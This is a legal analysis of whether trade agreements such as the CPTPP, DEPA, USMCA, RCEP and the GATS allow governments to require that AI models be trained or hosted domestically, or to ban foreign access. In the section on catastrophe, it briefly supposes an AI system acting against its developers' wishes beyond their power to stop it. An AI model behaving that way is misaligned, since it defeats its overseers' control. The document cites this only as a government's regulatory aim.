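The agreement defines computing facilities as "computer servers and storage devices for processing or storing information for commercial use". An inference server, which runs a finished model for users, clearly fits this definition. The storage device that holds the model's weights also fits, because a file of numbers is information.

A training cluster consists of thousands of networked servers that process information, so only "commercial use" is open to dispute. A company that trains a model to sell access to it is using the cluster commercially long before the first sale, just as a drug company uses its laboratory commercially before it has a drug to sell. A cluster that a university or defence laboratory uses to train a model for its own research probably falls outside the definition.

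The ban covers requirements to "use" servers in a country as well as to "locate" them there, so a government cannot avoid it by letting foreign developers rent local servers instead of building their own.

The ban covers only requirements to use servers in the regulating country itself. If Japan required developers to keep their clusters in Japan or in any of twenty approved countries, the rule would probably not breach Article 14.13, because a developer could comply without using servers in Japan. The American Diffusion Rule required 75% of computing power to be in the home country and allied countries together, and 50% to be in the home country. A CPTPP party could copy the 75% requirement with little risk under this article, but copying the 50% requirement would be much riskier.

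A government could also formally allow data centres abroad but require its own inspectors to certify every data centre, and never send them abroad. The EU-UK trade agreement expressly bans requiring companies to use facilities certified in the territory. Article 14.13 has no such wording, so a complainant would have to show that the certification scheme in practice prevented companies from using foreign data centres.

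### Covered persons and a country's own firms

A covered person is either a foreign-owned business in the territory, an "investor of a Party" or a "service supplier of a Party". Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither country belongs to the CPTPP. But the services chapter bases a company's nationality on where it is incorporated, whereas the GATS rule for commercial presence bases it on ownership. The British subsidiary of an American developer is therefore a British service supplier when it sells to customers in Japan.

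Article 10.10 lets a CPTPP government deny the benefits of the services chapter to a subsidiary of a non-member company if the subsidiary has no substantial business in any other CPTPP country. Article 14.2 makes the ban on server-location requirements in Article 14.13 subject to the "relevant provisions" of the services chapter, which probably include Article 10.10. An American developer could rely on Article 14.13 if its British subsidiary had engineers and customers in London, but probably not if the subsidiary had only a registered address there.

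The home-training rule is aimed mainly at domestic developers, so it matters whether the ban also protects a country's own firms. If Canada ordered Canadian developers to train in Canada, could Japan complain?

The wording supports Japan's position, because the definition covers a service supplier of "a Party" and Canada is a party. Elsewhere the drafters wrote "another Party" when they meant only foreigners, as in the source code rule four articles later. DFAT's *Electronic Commerce*, the digital chapter of the treaty between Australia and Indonesia, is narrower and requires a covered service supplier to be one "of the other Party". A Canadian company that builds a data centre in Chile may also qualify as an investor of a Party, since that term covers nationals of one party who invest in another.

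Japan has the better case, although no panel has interpreted the definition. Canada could argue that trade treaties exist to protect foreign business and that no government negotiates for the right to sue over another country's treatment of its own citizens, and a panel might find this attractive. But a rule that requires Canadian developers to use servers in Canada also takes customers away from Japanese data centres, so Japan would have its own trade interest.

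### A condition for conducting business

The home-hosting rule is almost exactly what the ban prohibits, because it requires a company to run its model on local servers in order to sell it to local users. The same is true of a home-training rule that applies to every model on the local market.

A ban on training abroad that applies only to domestic developers is less obviously a condition for doing business at home. The government could argue that the ban regulates what developers do overseas. But a developer that trained abroad would face penalties at home, so training at home would be a condition of operating there lawfully. A panel would probably agree with the complainant on this point unless the penalty were trivial.

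Governments have more freedom to offer financial incentives. A tax credit for training runs in the country does not breach Article 14.13, because a company can do business without it. The Diffusion Rule attached its 50% demand to an optional approval. An American cloud company that never applied for the approval could have kept doing business in the United States as before, so the demand would probably have fallen outside a ban worded like Article 14.13.

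### Weights as information, source code and digital products

Article 14.11 requires each party to allow the "cross-border transfer of information by electronic means" when the transfer is for a covered person's business. Such transfers include sending model weights to a foreign data centre, sending a question to a model hosted abroad, and receiving its answer. The law firm White & Case noted in 2023 that AI depends heavily on data flows and cloud services that digital trade rules already cover.

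The transfer rule and the server rule therefore apply to different measures. A government that requires companies to keep a copy of their weights at home but lets them send other copies abroad breaches only the server rule. A ban on exporting weights breaches the transfer rule, even if it doesn't specify where servers must be. The home-hosting rule breaches both, because it requires local servers and prevents local users from sending their questions to a model abroad.

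The more natural reading of Article 14.11 of the CPTPP is that its transfer rule covers exports of weights, and that a government imposing a foreign-access ban must then justify the restriction. Such a government would object that this reading turns ordinary export controls into breaches of the CPTPP. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Mexico and New Zealand all take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate controls on sensitive technology. These controls cover software and technical data sent electronically, and the six governments are unlikely to have meant to outlaw them. But they did not need to exclude export controls from Article 14.11, because the CPTPP has a security exception.

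Licensing systems are harder to judge. A government that grants every complete application within a week arguably still allows transfers, especially since the parties recognise in Article 14.11 that each may have its own requirements. A presumption of refusal, which the Diffusion Rule applied to most of the world, would not satisfy the duty to allow them.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP forbids a government to demand the source code of foreign-owned software as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using it. The rule covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The agreement does not define source code, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the term includes model weights. Weights determine how a model behaves, and a company protects them as closely as a software firm protects its code. But programmers write source code in a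 language people can read, whereas training produces weights automatically, as billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. In that respect weights are closer to compiled software, the machine-readable version of a program, which the rule does not mention.

The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, extends its source code rule to algorithms expressed in the code. The International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) gives the agreement's definition of an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". This describes the program that trains or runs a model better than the weights. Under either treaty, a government that demanded the weights for inspection before allowing a model onto the market would probably not breach the source code rule, but one that also demanded the training code might.

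Article 14.17 has little bearing on location rules, which seldom require anyone to hand over code. Article 14.4 may matter more. It forbids a government to treat "digital products" from another party worse than similar products, and the definition covers any digitally encoded product that is made for commercial sale or distribution and can be transmitted electronically. Model weights that a developer licenses to customers fit this definition well. If Australia barred models trained in Singapore from its market but admitted similar models trained elsewhere, Singapore would have a claim. The claim is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer then sells use of the model rather than the model itself.

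### What the chapter leaves out

Chapter 14 does not apply to government procurement, to information held or processed for a government, or to measures related to that information. A health ministry can therefore require its contractors to process patient records only with models hosted in the country. The exclusion does not cover private hospitals that keep their own records.

Covered persons do not include financial institutions such as banks and insurers, so a financial regulator may require banks to run AI models on domestic servers, even though the government could not impose the same requirement on supermarkets. A foreign developer that wants to sell to those banks is still a covered person, but the requirement binds only the banks. The USMCA partly closes this gap by banning local-server requirements in finance as long as regulators have immediate and continuing access to the data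 abroad.

Finally, Article 14.13 does not apply to listed non-conforming measures. Under the CPTPP's services and investment chapters, a government opens every sector except those it reserves in annexes. One annex lists existing measures that a government may keep, and another lists sectors in which it may also adopt stricter measures later. Article 14.2 extends these reservations to the rules on data transfers, digital products and server location. A government with a broad reservation for social services, for example, could require AI used there to be hosted domestically. A complainant should therefore check the defending country's annexes first.

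The CPTPP is still much stricter than the GATS in this respect. The ban in Article 14.13 applies unless the defending government reserved the sector in advance, so a complainant does not have to find a commitment that covers language models.

### DEPA before and after its Protocol

DEPA's server-location rule originally had no legal force. In the 2020 agreement, *Text of the DEPA* (published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry), the parties only "affirm their level of commitments" on data transfers (Article 4.3) and computing facilities (Article 4.4), then quote clauses worded like the CPTPP's. The quoted clauses refer to covered persons, which the data module does not define. Annex 14-A excludes both articles from dispute settlement, and Annex I provides that they create no rights or obligations between the parties under the agreement.

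This approach suited Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, which had all signed the CPTPP and did not need a second set of commitments. It offered little to a newcomer such as South Korea, which had no CPTPP commitments to affirm.

The three founders signed a Protocol in July 2023 that amended DEPA's rules on server location and data transfers. Costa Rica's accession bill, *Aprobación de la Adhesión de la República de Costa Rica* (2025), includes an official Spanish translation. The Protocol replaced Article 4.4 with a direct prohibition on requiring "a person of a Party" to use or locate computing facilities in a party's territory as a condition for doing business there. It rewrote Article 4.3 as a direct duty to allow data transfers. It also ended Annex 14-A and Annex I, and a footnote confirms that dispute settlement now covers both articles. The Protocol took effect in March 2024, so the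 2020 text is out of date on these points. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in *Protocol to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, describes the Protocol's purpose as reinforcing the "legal certainty and enforceability" of key rules.

The Protocol also bears on whether a country's own firms can benefit. The new articles protect a person of "a Party", while the new digital products rule refers to a person of "another Party". Since the drafters used both phrases in one short document, DEPA supports the argument that domestic developers are protected at least as strongly as the CPTPP does.

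DEPA's exclusions resemble the CPTPP's. It excludes government procurement and government information, except in the articles on those subjects, and financial services, except for electronic payments. The Protocol adds an exclusion for measures that a government considers necessary to protect indigenous rights and interests, including Māori knowledge in New Zealand, provided the measures are not disguised trade restrictions. DEPA has no lists of non-conforming measures, so a party cannot rely on a reservation for a particular sector. It also has no source code rule.

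The agreement now has five members. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry lists South Korea's entry as May 2024 and Costa Rica's as September 2026 in *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*. Both accepted the Protocol. China, Canada, Peru, the United Arab Emirates, El Salvador, Ukraine, Uruguay and Thailand have applied, and Peru concluded its talks in substance in January 2026, according to the *Joint Press Release on the Substantive Conclusion of Discussions* (2026) from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

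DEPA mostly duplicates the CPTPP between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Its main effect is to bind South Korea, which has a large AI industry and has not joined the CPTPP, and Costa Rica, which is not yet a CPTPP member. Ministers welcomed the substantial conclusion of Costa Rica's CPTPP talks in May 2026 (Government of Peru, *Joint Ministerial Statement on Costa Rica's Accession Process to the CPTPP*, 2026).

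### The USMCA and RCEP

Two other treaties contain nearly the same ban but differ in how easily a government can justify a breach. One is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asian trade agreement signed in 2020 by China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the ten countries then in ASEAN.

| Treaty | Policy exception in the server-location article | Can another party bring a dispute? |
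|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Yes, and a panel reviews its conditions | Yes |
| DEPA since March 2024 | Yes, in the CPTPP's words | Yes |
| USMCA | None | Yes |
| RCEP | Yes, and the government that adopts the measure decides whether it is necessary | No |

The USMCA's Article 19.12 contains only the ban. A government that breaches it must rely on exceptions elsewhere in the treaty, either the closed list of aims taken from GATS Article XIV or a security exception. If Washington adopted the home-hosting rule, Canada could challenge it under the USMCA, and not every legitimate public aim would count as a defence.

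The USMCA's data-transfer rule is also relevant to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. It forbids a government to "prohibit or restrict" transfers, which leaves less room for licensing than the CPTPP's duty to allow them. While the order was in force, a software firm in Toronto could not send questions to Fable 5 or receive answers. Canada could have argued that the order restricted transfers for the firm's business, and the United States would have had to invoke the agreement's security exception.

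RCEP's server rule, Article 12.14, contains the same ban as the CPTPP's, but its exceptions undo most of it. The parallel article on data transfers, reproduced in NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions*, lets a government adopt any measure "that it considers necessary" for a legitimate public policy objective, and a footnote confirms that the implementing party decides what is necessary. Measures for essential security interests "shall not be disputed by other Parties". The server rule uses the same formula. Other parties can contest only whether a public policy measure is arbitrary discrimination or a disguised trade restriction, and no RCEP panel can rule on that because the e-commerce chapter is outside dispute settlement. The Japan Economic Foundation suggests that the wide discretion may reflect China's wishes.

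Japan, Australia, New Zealand and four ASEAN countries belong to both the CPTPP and RCEP, and the CPTPP remains the effective limit on the location rules they can apply to each other. China could adopt any of the four model rules without much risk under RCEP. If it joined the CPTPP or DEPA, it would have to defend its data laws before a panel.

### The WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce

A group of WTO members announced in January 2019 that they would negotiate rules on digital trade. The provisions of the CPTPP and USMCA were the most detailed proposals in these talks, according to *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*. If the talks had produced a similar ban, it would have bound the EU, China and perhaps the United States. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew American support for the proposals on data flows, server location and source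 code, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The negotiators dropped these subjects and finished a narrower text in July 2024.

The text in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) contains no rule on server location, data transfers in general or source code. Its commitments concern matters such as electronic signatures, paperless customs, consumer protection and spam. The parties recognise the benefits of letting internet users choose their own services and applications, but under the same article this recognition does not require any particular measure. On cybersecurity, governments need only "endeavour" to take risk-based approaches. None of these provisions would help a complainant challenge a hosting requirement.

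Two of the agreement's articles are marginally relevant. Article 11 bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, so a party could not replace a hosting requirement with a tariff on answers from foreign models. Article 18 requires governments to publish measures of general application promptly and, except in emergencies, by the time they take effect. An unpublished review framework like the American one would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but the United States has not joined. The agreement adopts the general and security exceptions of the GATT and the GATS. In 2024, the United States complained that the text fell short, particularly on essential security.

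The E-Commerce Agreement's legal status is disputed. In 2025 its supporters twice asked the WTO to add it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding agreement, which covers treaties that bind only the members that accept them, but they did not get the required consent of all members. On 28 March 2026, 66 members decided to go ahead with interim arrangements. Together they account for about 70% of world trade, according to eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). The agreement will enter into force when 45 members have deposited their acceptances. Its supporters were still discussing ratification in June, according to World Trade Scanner's *E-Commerce Agreement May Move to Plurilateral Frame Soon* (2026). The United States stayed out, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017 (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026).

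The Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the talks, has called the arrangement a "seemingly illegal plurilateral deal". India and South Africa have argued since 2021 that groups of members cannot create new WTO rules without every member's consent. The objection is strong against any attempt to present the agreement as WTO law or enforce it through the WTO's dispute system, but weak against the agreement as a separate treaty, because governments may make binding promises to one another without asking third countries. Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis* describes the interim arrangement as a legally binding treaty among its signatories that expires once the WTO incorporates the agreement. Under Article 3, it creates no obligations for WTO members that have not accepted it.

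The outcome of this dispute hardly affects location rules for AI, since Article 3 also leaves existing GATS commitments untouched.

### The four rules under the CPTPP and DEPA

The home-hosting rule breaches both agreements more clearly than it breaches the GATS. It is an ordinary server-location requirement, and it also stops local users from sending information to models abroad. A CPTPP party could avoid the breach by limiting the rule to banks, government data or a sector it has reserved.

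The home-training rule also breaches both agreements when it applies to foreign developers or to foreign-owned developers in the country. For locally owned developers, it is a breach only if the agreements protect a country's own firms, as the wording of both suggests they do. If the rule also keeps foreign-trained models off the market, the claim about digital products strengthens the case for a breach.

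A trusted-provider rule breaches neither server-location article, partly because both exclude procurement, but more basically because the rule concerns who controls a provider, while Articles 14.13 and 4.4 concern where its servers are. Extending the rule to private buyers would still not breach them unless it also specified a location, but it would raise a problem under the CPTPP's national treatment obligations for services and investment. Even if limited to government procurement, the rule may breach the CPTPP's procurement chapter, which protects foreign-owned local suppliers in the same way as the Government Procurement Agreement.

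The foreign-access ban probably breaches the data-transfer rules of the CPTPP and DEPA. A developer forbidden to send weights to a data centre in another party's territory, or to answer questions from a business customer there, cannot transfer information for its business. A licensing system that routinely approved such transfers might comply. Barring foreign nationals from using the model inside the country does not breach the data-transfer rules, because no information crosses a border.

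## Which aims count as legitimate

The general exceptions in the GATS excuse a breach only if it serves one of the aims they list. The CPTPP and DEPA excuse server-location rules that serve any "legitimate public policy objective", a phrase neither agreement defines. Under all three treaties, the government must also show that the rule is no stricter than its aim requires and is not disguised protectionism.

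### The closed list in the GATS

Article XIV of the *General Agreement on Trade in Services* excuses five kinds of measure. Two of them concern taxes. The other three are measures necessary:

- to protect public morals or to maintain public order (paragraph a);
- to protect human, animal or plant life or health (paragraph b);
- to secure compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with the GATS, including laws on fraud, on the privacy of personal data and on safety (paragraph c).

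A footnote allows a government to invoke the public order exception only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to "one of the fundamental interests of society". It sets no such condition for public morals.

The word "including" in paragraph (c) leaves the range of laws open, so a government may also cite its laws on trade secrets or computer crime. But the law must impose duties. In 1990 a panel held that the matching clause in the GATT covers measures that enforce obligations under a law, not measures that merely advance the law's objectives. India lost on a similar point in 2016, when it tried to justify a rule favouring Indian solar cells partly by citing non-binding policy documents. The American review of new AI models is voluntary, at least on paper, so the United States could hardly defend a location rule as a way of securing compliance with it.

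### Public morals and public order before panels

In the online gambling case, the panel defined public morals as "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community maintains, and accepted that these standards differ between societies and over time. It defined public order as the preservation of a society's fundamental interests, as reflected in its policies and laws. American concerns about money laundering, organised crime and gambling by children fell within these definitions.

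Later rulings have continued to read public morals broadly, and panels seldom reject the aim a government names. In 2014 the EU argued that its concern about the cruelty of seal hunting was a matter of public morals, and the Appellate Body held that a panel need not identify the exact content of the moral standard. In 2020 the United States used public morals to defend tariffs on Chinese goods, which it described as a response to the theft of American technology. The panel accepted that standards against theft and misappropriation could count as public morals, but found that the United States had not shown how the tariffs were necessary to protect them.

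Much depends on how broadly a panel describes the aim. Bao (2026), in *Public Policy Defences in the Name of Security*, compares a dispute in which the panel described the aim broadly with one in which the panel described it narrowly. The first concerned Brazil's tax exemptions for makers of digital television equipment who used Brazilian goods. The panel treated domestic supply of the equipment as "merely intermediate", and accepted the wider purpose of bridging the digital divide and promoting social inclusion as a matter of public morals. The second concerned EU limits on palm oil fuel. The panel described the aim as limiting emissions from changes in land use, although the EU had asked it to consider climate change, biodiversity and the moral concerns of Europeans. Bao finds the panel's reasons for the narrow description unconvincing.

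A government defending the home-training rule would want the panel to describe the rule's aim as preventing a catastrophe. A complainant would prefer "keeping computer clusters within reach of inspectors", an aim that sounds less important and is easier to achieve by other means.

### The open clause in the CPTPP

Article 14.13(3) excuses a server-location requirement that pursues a legitimate public policy objective, but no panel has interpreted that phrase. The nearest guidance comes from the WTO's agreement on technical regulations, which also refers to legitimate objectives and gives examples such as national security, health and safety. In 2012 the Appellate Body read "legitimate" in that agreement to mean lawful, justifiable or proper. The CPTPP's preamble lists examples of legitimate public welfare objectives, including public health, safety, financial stability and public morals.

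Some governments have since specified which aims they consider legitimate. When the EU and Japan added rules on data flows to their trade agreement in 2024, they included a note listing cybersecurity and "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the legitimate objectives. The note does not bind a CPTPP panel. But Japan belongs to the CPTPP, and a panel would have difficulty calling AI safety an improper aim when a party to the agreement has recognised it in nearly the same context.

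Article 29.1 of the CPTPP also incorporates paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) of GATS Article XIV and applies them to several chapters, including those on services and electronic commerce, but not to the investment chapter. These exceptions matter because the open clause excuses only breaches of the article that contains it. If Canada barred models trained in Singapore from its market, for example, it would breach the rule on digital products in Article 14.4, which has no such clause. Canada would then have to show that its aim is on the GATS list or invoke the security exception. DEPA likewise combines an open clause for server location with the GATS exceptions.

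### EU–Energy Package

The most useful precedent for AI is *EU–Energy Package*, a dispute about gas pipelines. Russia complained in 2014 about EU energy laws that applied stricter rules to foreign-controlled companies. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania implemented an EU directive with laws that required pipeline operators under foreign control to get a certificate. Regulators had to refuse it if the operator would put the security of energy supply at risk. Operators under EU control faced no such check. The panel found a breach of national treatment, and the EU argued that the check was necessary to maintain public order.

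The WTO panel report *Certain Measures Relating to the Energy Sector* (2018) was the first to interpret "genuine and sufficiently serious threat". The panel began with the interest under threat, security of energy supply. Russia accepted that this is a fundamental interest of society, but accused the EU of keeping the term vague so that it could shut out Russian gas. The panel required only a minimum of clarity and considered the EU's explanation clear enough. The EU had cited the International Energy Agency's definition, the uninterrupted availability of energy at an affordable price. Japan, a third party, argued that security of supply is a means to higher aims and not a fundamental interest in itself. The panel rejected the distinction because most interests of society serve some other interest.

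The panel read "genuine" as referring to how likely the threat is and "sufficiently serious" as referring to how grave its effects would be. Russia wanted proof that the threat was significantly likely, but the panel required only a real possibility, as opposed to "an imaginary or very remote risk", and did not require the harm to have happened already. It added that the gravity of a threat may affect whether it counts as genuine.

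The EU argued that a foreign government may have reasons to disrupt Europe's gas supply, that a pipeline operator is able to disrupt it, and that the government has the means to make the operator do so. For the first point, the EU cited the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and the interruptions of Russian gas to Ukraine in 2006 and 2009. On the third, the panel saw no need for state ownership, because a private company is subject to the laws of its home country and its government can also offer it benefits or threaten to withdraw them. Russia objected that EU law already prohibited the conduct the EU feared, but the panel pointed out that the EU was worried about operators that would break the law. The threat was serious because gas travels through fixed pipes, and a long interruption in winter could leave homes and hospitals without heating.

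The check on foreign operators also passed the necessity test. The defence failed only at the last stage, because operators under EU control can have business or family ties abroad too, and the EU laws did not assess these operators at all. According to Bao, a lighter check on them would arguably have saved the measure. *Managing Risks as a GATT Exception under GATT Article XX(j)* (2024) describes the report as still "under indefinite appeal", so later panels may follow its reasoning but need not.

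Bao concludes that WTO tribunals are more receptive to security claims that are closer to traditional defence, and contrasts the EU's success on most points with India's defeat over solar cells. Two disputes are weak evidence for a pattern. The wording of the exceptions explains much of the difference, since India had to prove that solar cells were in short supply, while the EU had to prove a threat. The panel that accepted the EU's public order aim also rejected its use of the short-supply exception to justify a separate measure on gas infrastructure.

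### Theft, inspection and catastrophe

Preventing the theft of weights fits paragraph (c) of GATS Article XIV, because most countries have laws against stealing trade secrets and breaking into computers. But a complainant would argue that a home-hosting rule supports these laws without enforcing anyone's duty under them, since the laws apply to the thief and the rule applies to the developer. The government could answer this objection by first requiring developers to protect their weights, and then defending the location rule as a way of enforcing that requirement. It could also invoke public morals, following the panel in the 2020 tariff case, or public order if criminals or a hostile state could do serious damage with the stolen model. Under the CPTPP, theft prevention is almost certainly a legitimate objective.

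Giving inspectors access to the training site can also fall under paragraph (c), which mentions safety, but only if developers in that country have binding safety duties for the inspectors to enforce. Where such duties exist, *EU–Energy Package* supports the government. The EU argued there that its authorities would find it harder to investigate foreign-controlled operators, and the panel thought this a reasonable inference, since the authorities' powers end at the border. Under the CPTPP, supervising a dangerous technology should count as a legitimate aim even without a specific law behind it.

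A government worried about catastrophe has the widest choice of headings. It might fear that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon, or that an AI system will act against its developers' wishes and they will be unable to stop it. Paragraph (b) covers threats to human life, and the headings for public order and safety laws are also available. Experts disagree about how likely such events are, but in a 2001 dispute over asbestos the Appellate Body allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists. The EU–Energy Package panel's remark about gravity also helps, because a very grave danger may qualify as genuine at a fairly low probability.

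The harder task for a government that cites catastrophic risk is to explain why location matters, since training a dangerous model at home does not in itself make it safer. The government would probably argue that a domestic location protects the model against theft or gives inspectors access. Citing catastrophe makes the aim weightier, but the government still needs one of these narrower arguments. The foreign-access ban is different because it directly keeps a dangerous capability from some potential attackers, unless they can get the same help from another country's model.

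### Privacy

Privacy is explicitly listed in the GATS and is the safest aim for a home-hosting rule, because people type medical, legal and family matters into chatbots. But paragraph (c) requires the privacy law itself to be consistent with the GATS. If the law's only relevant provision is a duty to store data locally, and that duty breaches the GATS, the government cannot cite the law to justify the breach.

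The privacy defence is much weaker for the home-training rule. It would work where developers train on residents' health records, but a rule covering every frontier model would also apply to training on data with no personal information. The privacy heading protects individuals, so keeping company secrets or government files at home is a separate aim.

### Foreign orders and continuity of supply

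Governments often describe their wish to be free of foreign legal orders as sovereignty. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, observes that "data sovereignty" can refer to information security, privacy, the economic rights of communities or national development, and that this ambiguity often obscures a government's aim. In a trade dispute, the government would have to choose which of these aims to invoke, because only some of them are on the GATS list.

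Sovereignty as such is not on the list, so a panel would ask which interest is in danger and how. The EU–Energy Package panel's answer to Japan allows a government to treat control over its tax records or police databases as a fundamental interest, even if that control mainly serves other ends. A general preference for autonomy would probably fail because it identifies no threat. Where personal data is involved, the government can also rely on privacy.

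The EU's three circumstances apply fairly easily to AI. A foreign government may want information or leverage, a cloud company can hand over data or stop its service, and laws such as the US CLOUD Act and American export controls can be used to compel the company to do so. In the gas dispute, the EU could not cite a foreign-controlled pipeline operator that had cut off supply. The June 2026 order is stronger evidence because it led to users around the world losing access to two AI models.

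Continuity of supply is therefore a plausible public order aim, though the panel would still ask how serious an interruption could be. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks and could use other models in the meantime. Losing a cloud provider would be much more serious for a public body, because its records and software may all be hosted there and can take months to move. The argument is strongest for services such as hospitals, courts and benefit payments, and weakest for an office that uses a chatbot to draft letters.

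Neither aim gives much support to the home-hosting rule, since a foreign company with local servers must still obey its own government. The EU–Energy Package panel asked only whether a measure was "not incapable" of serving its aim at this stage, but a rule that leaves control with the same foreign company might fail even that test. The trusted-provider rule fits these aims better, particularly if the domestic provider holds its own copy of the weights.

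### Building a domestic industry

Building a domestic AI industry is the only candidate aim that the GATS exceptions do not list. *General exceptions under the GATS* (Delimatsis and Gargne, 2020) describes the exceptions as a way to balance open trade against "non-economic policy goals" such as health, safety and public order. Under the Brazilian television case, a government may present domestic supply as a step towards a public moral aim, but it must then defend the rule by that wider aim. Brazil still lost because the panel did not find its measure necessary.

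A government might present industrial policy as security of supply. India argued that dependence on imported solar cells left it vulnerable and that it needed "domestic resilience". The Appellate Body found that India should have given due regard to imports when it assessed the available supply. Bao reads the ruling as rejecting the assumption that imports are inherently risky, which leaves room for a government with evidence that a particular foreign supply is unreliable. The short-supply exception that India used is only in the GATT, so it could cover chips but not cloud services.

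The CPTPP's open wording gives industrial policy a slightly better chance of counting as legitimate, since governments pursue it openly and lawfully, but a panel would probably still reject it. Almost every server-location requirement brings investment to the country that imposes it, so if attracting investment were a legitimate objective, the exception would allow most of what the ban forbids.

### The EU's reliance on public order

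The European Commission justifies the purchasing rules in its Cloud and AI Development Act on public order grounds. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, link dependence on foreign-controlled cloud providers to espionage, sabotage, data manipulation and political coercion. They also cite the Government Procurement Agreement, the relevant agreement for government purchasing, whose Article III:2(a) allows measures necessary to protect "public morals, order or safety". Unlike the GATS public order exception, this article has no footnote requiring a serious threat to a fundamental interest, so the EU may face a less demanding test than it did in its gas dispute. A panel could still apply the GATS definition, since the two exceptions use nearly the same words.

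Much of the proposal fits the reasoning in *EU–Energy Package*, because it ties the higher assurance levels to an assessment of the risk to public order. However, the recitals stretch that term by including economic security risks and by counting monopoly pricing among the dangers of foreign dependence. Overcharging harms the public budget, but it is hard to see as a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

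The proposal's industrial aims would give a complainant more useful evidence. The Commission wants public purchasing to create opportunities for smaller European providers. In tenders for cloud services and AI systems, public bodies would have to award points for European added value, which includes using hardware designed or made in the Union. The recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120. The Commission could reply that it pursues industrial competitiveness under a separate legal basis, mainly through research and investment programmes. That reply is weaker for the added-value points, which are part of the purchasing rules and have no obvious connection with espionage or sabotage.

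The EU used similar wording in its 2019 regulation on foreign investment, which lets member states screen investors on grounds of "security or public order". Velten (2020), in *The Investment Screening Regulation and Its Screening Ground “Security or Public Order”*, argues that the WTO's understanding of these words undermines the regulation's goals, one of which was to gain leverage for better treatment of European investors abroad. The cloud proposal has the same difficulty where it requires a country approved for level 3 to open its cloud market to European providers. That condition may help the EU in negotiations, but it is hard to defend on security grounds, because a closed market abroad does not make a provider more likely to spy on a European ministry.

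Critics who want more European control also object to the reliance on public order. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) calculate that the public order threshold keeps about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1, without an assessment under the Act's risk criteria. They fear that the framework will set a maximum for sovereignty requirements instead of a minimum, and recommend dropping the threshold or at least defining public order broadly. In the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), Irion warns that the proposal could even prevent public bodies from choosing a European alternative.

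Their figure also shows a legal weakness that they do not discuss in these terms. Level 1 is the lowest level and discriminates least, but it may be the hardest to defend. It still favours providers and servers in the Union, and the EU would impose it on activities that do not count as important for public order under its own test. The Commission calls level 1 a baseline that reduces vulnerabilities across the public sector, but a panel could reasonably ask which threat to public order justifies it.

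Dropping the threshold would give public bodies more freedom under EU law but make the higher levels harder to defend under the procurement agreement. A broad definition would help less than Warso and Irion suggest, because a panel would interpret the treaty's words for itself. The EU needs the public order defence mainly against parties such as Japan, whose companies have a stronger claim under the agreement than American or Chinese ones.

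## Whether the restriction goes further than its aim requires

Naming an acceptable aim is only a small part of a government's defence. Paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) of GATS Article XIV excuse a measure only if it is "necessary" for the aim, and under the article's opening words a government may not apply it in a discriminatory or protectionist way. The CPTPP and DEPA attach similar conditions to server-location rules. The WTO rulings that best explain the GATS conditions concern online betting and tax havens.

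### The necessity test in the betting case

Antigua and Barbuda challenged three American federal laws that together banned companies from taking remote bets across state or national borders. In its 2005 ruling on the American defence, the WTO's Appellate Body set out the steps a panel should follow.

A panel first considers how important the aim is, and it accepts strict measures more readily when the interest is vital. In the betting case, the panel ranked protection against money laundering, fraud and underage gambling alongside protection against a deadly health risk.

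It then considers how much the measure contributes to the aim. The panel found that the laws must help at least to some extent, because a complete ban on remote betting reduces its harm. It found the argument about organised crime less persuasive, because the United States had offered no concrete evidence that remote betting was especially vulnerable to it.

The panel also considers how much the measure restricts trade. A ban restricts trade severely, but the panel gave this little weight because remote betting posed special problems. Bets were fast, numerous and nearly anonymous, almost anyone could set up a site, and gamblers played alone.

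Finally, the panel compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. An alternative counts only if the government could adopt it without prohibitive cost or substantial technical difficulty, and if it would give the level of protection the government has chosen. A measure that merely helps achieve its aim does not pass, because the Appellate Body placed "necessary" much closer to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution to".

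The defending government must first make a prima facie case on these points. The complainant then has to propose a specific alternative, and the government must show why that alternative is not reasonably available. The government need not identify and refute every possible alternative itself, a burden the Appellate Body called impracticable and often impossible.

The panel had ruled against the United States because it refused to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling because negotiations have an uncertain result and so cannot be compared with a law. It was up to Antigua to propose alternatives, and it had proposed no others that addressed the special problems of remote betting, so the American laws passed the necessity test.

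Four years later, the United States did better as a complainant in the dispute over online music. In that dispute, China also defended a rule that only certain state-owned companies could import books and films, on the ground that those companies screened the content. The United States proposed that government officials do the screening instead. China could not show that this would be an undue burden, so its defence failed.

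The American Law Institute comment on the betting case, *United States*, identifies an apparent contradiction in the test. Panels are supposed to weigh a measure's benefits against the harm it does to trade, yet they must accept the level of protection the government has chosen. A panel that truly accepted a goal of zero online fraud could never find that the last bit of protection restricted trade too much. In practice, governments usually keep their chosen level, and the parties argue over whether a less restrictive alternative could achieve it.

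A panel decides for itself whether a measure is necessary and need not accept what ministers or legislators said about it. Security exceptions give governments more discretion because they cover measures a state "considers necessary".

### The opening words of Article XIV

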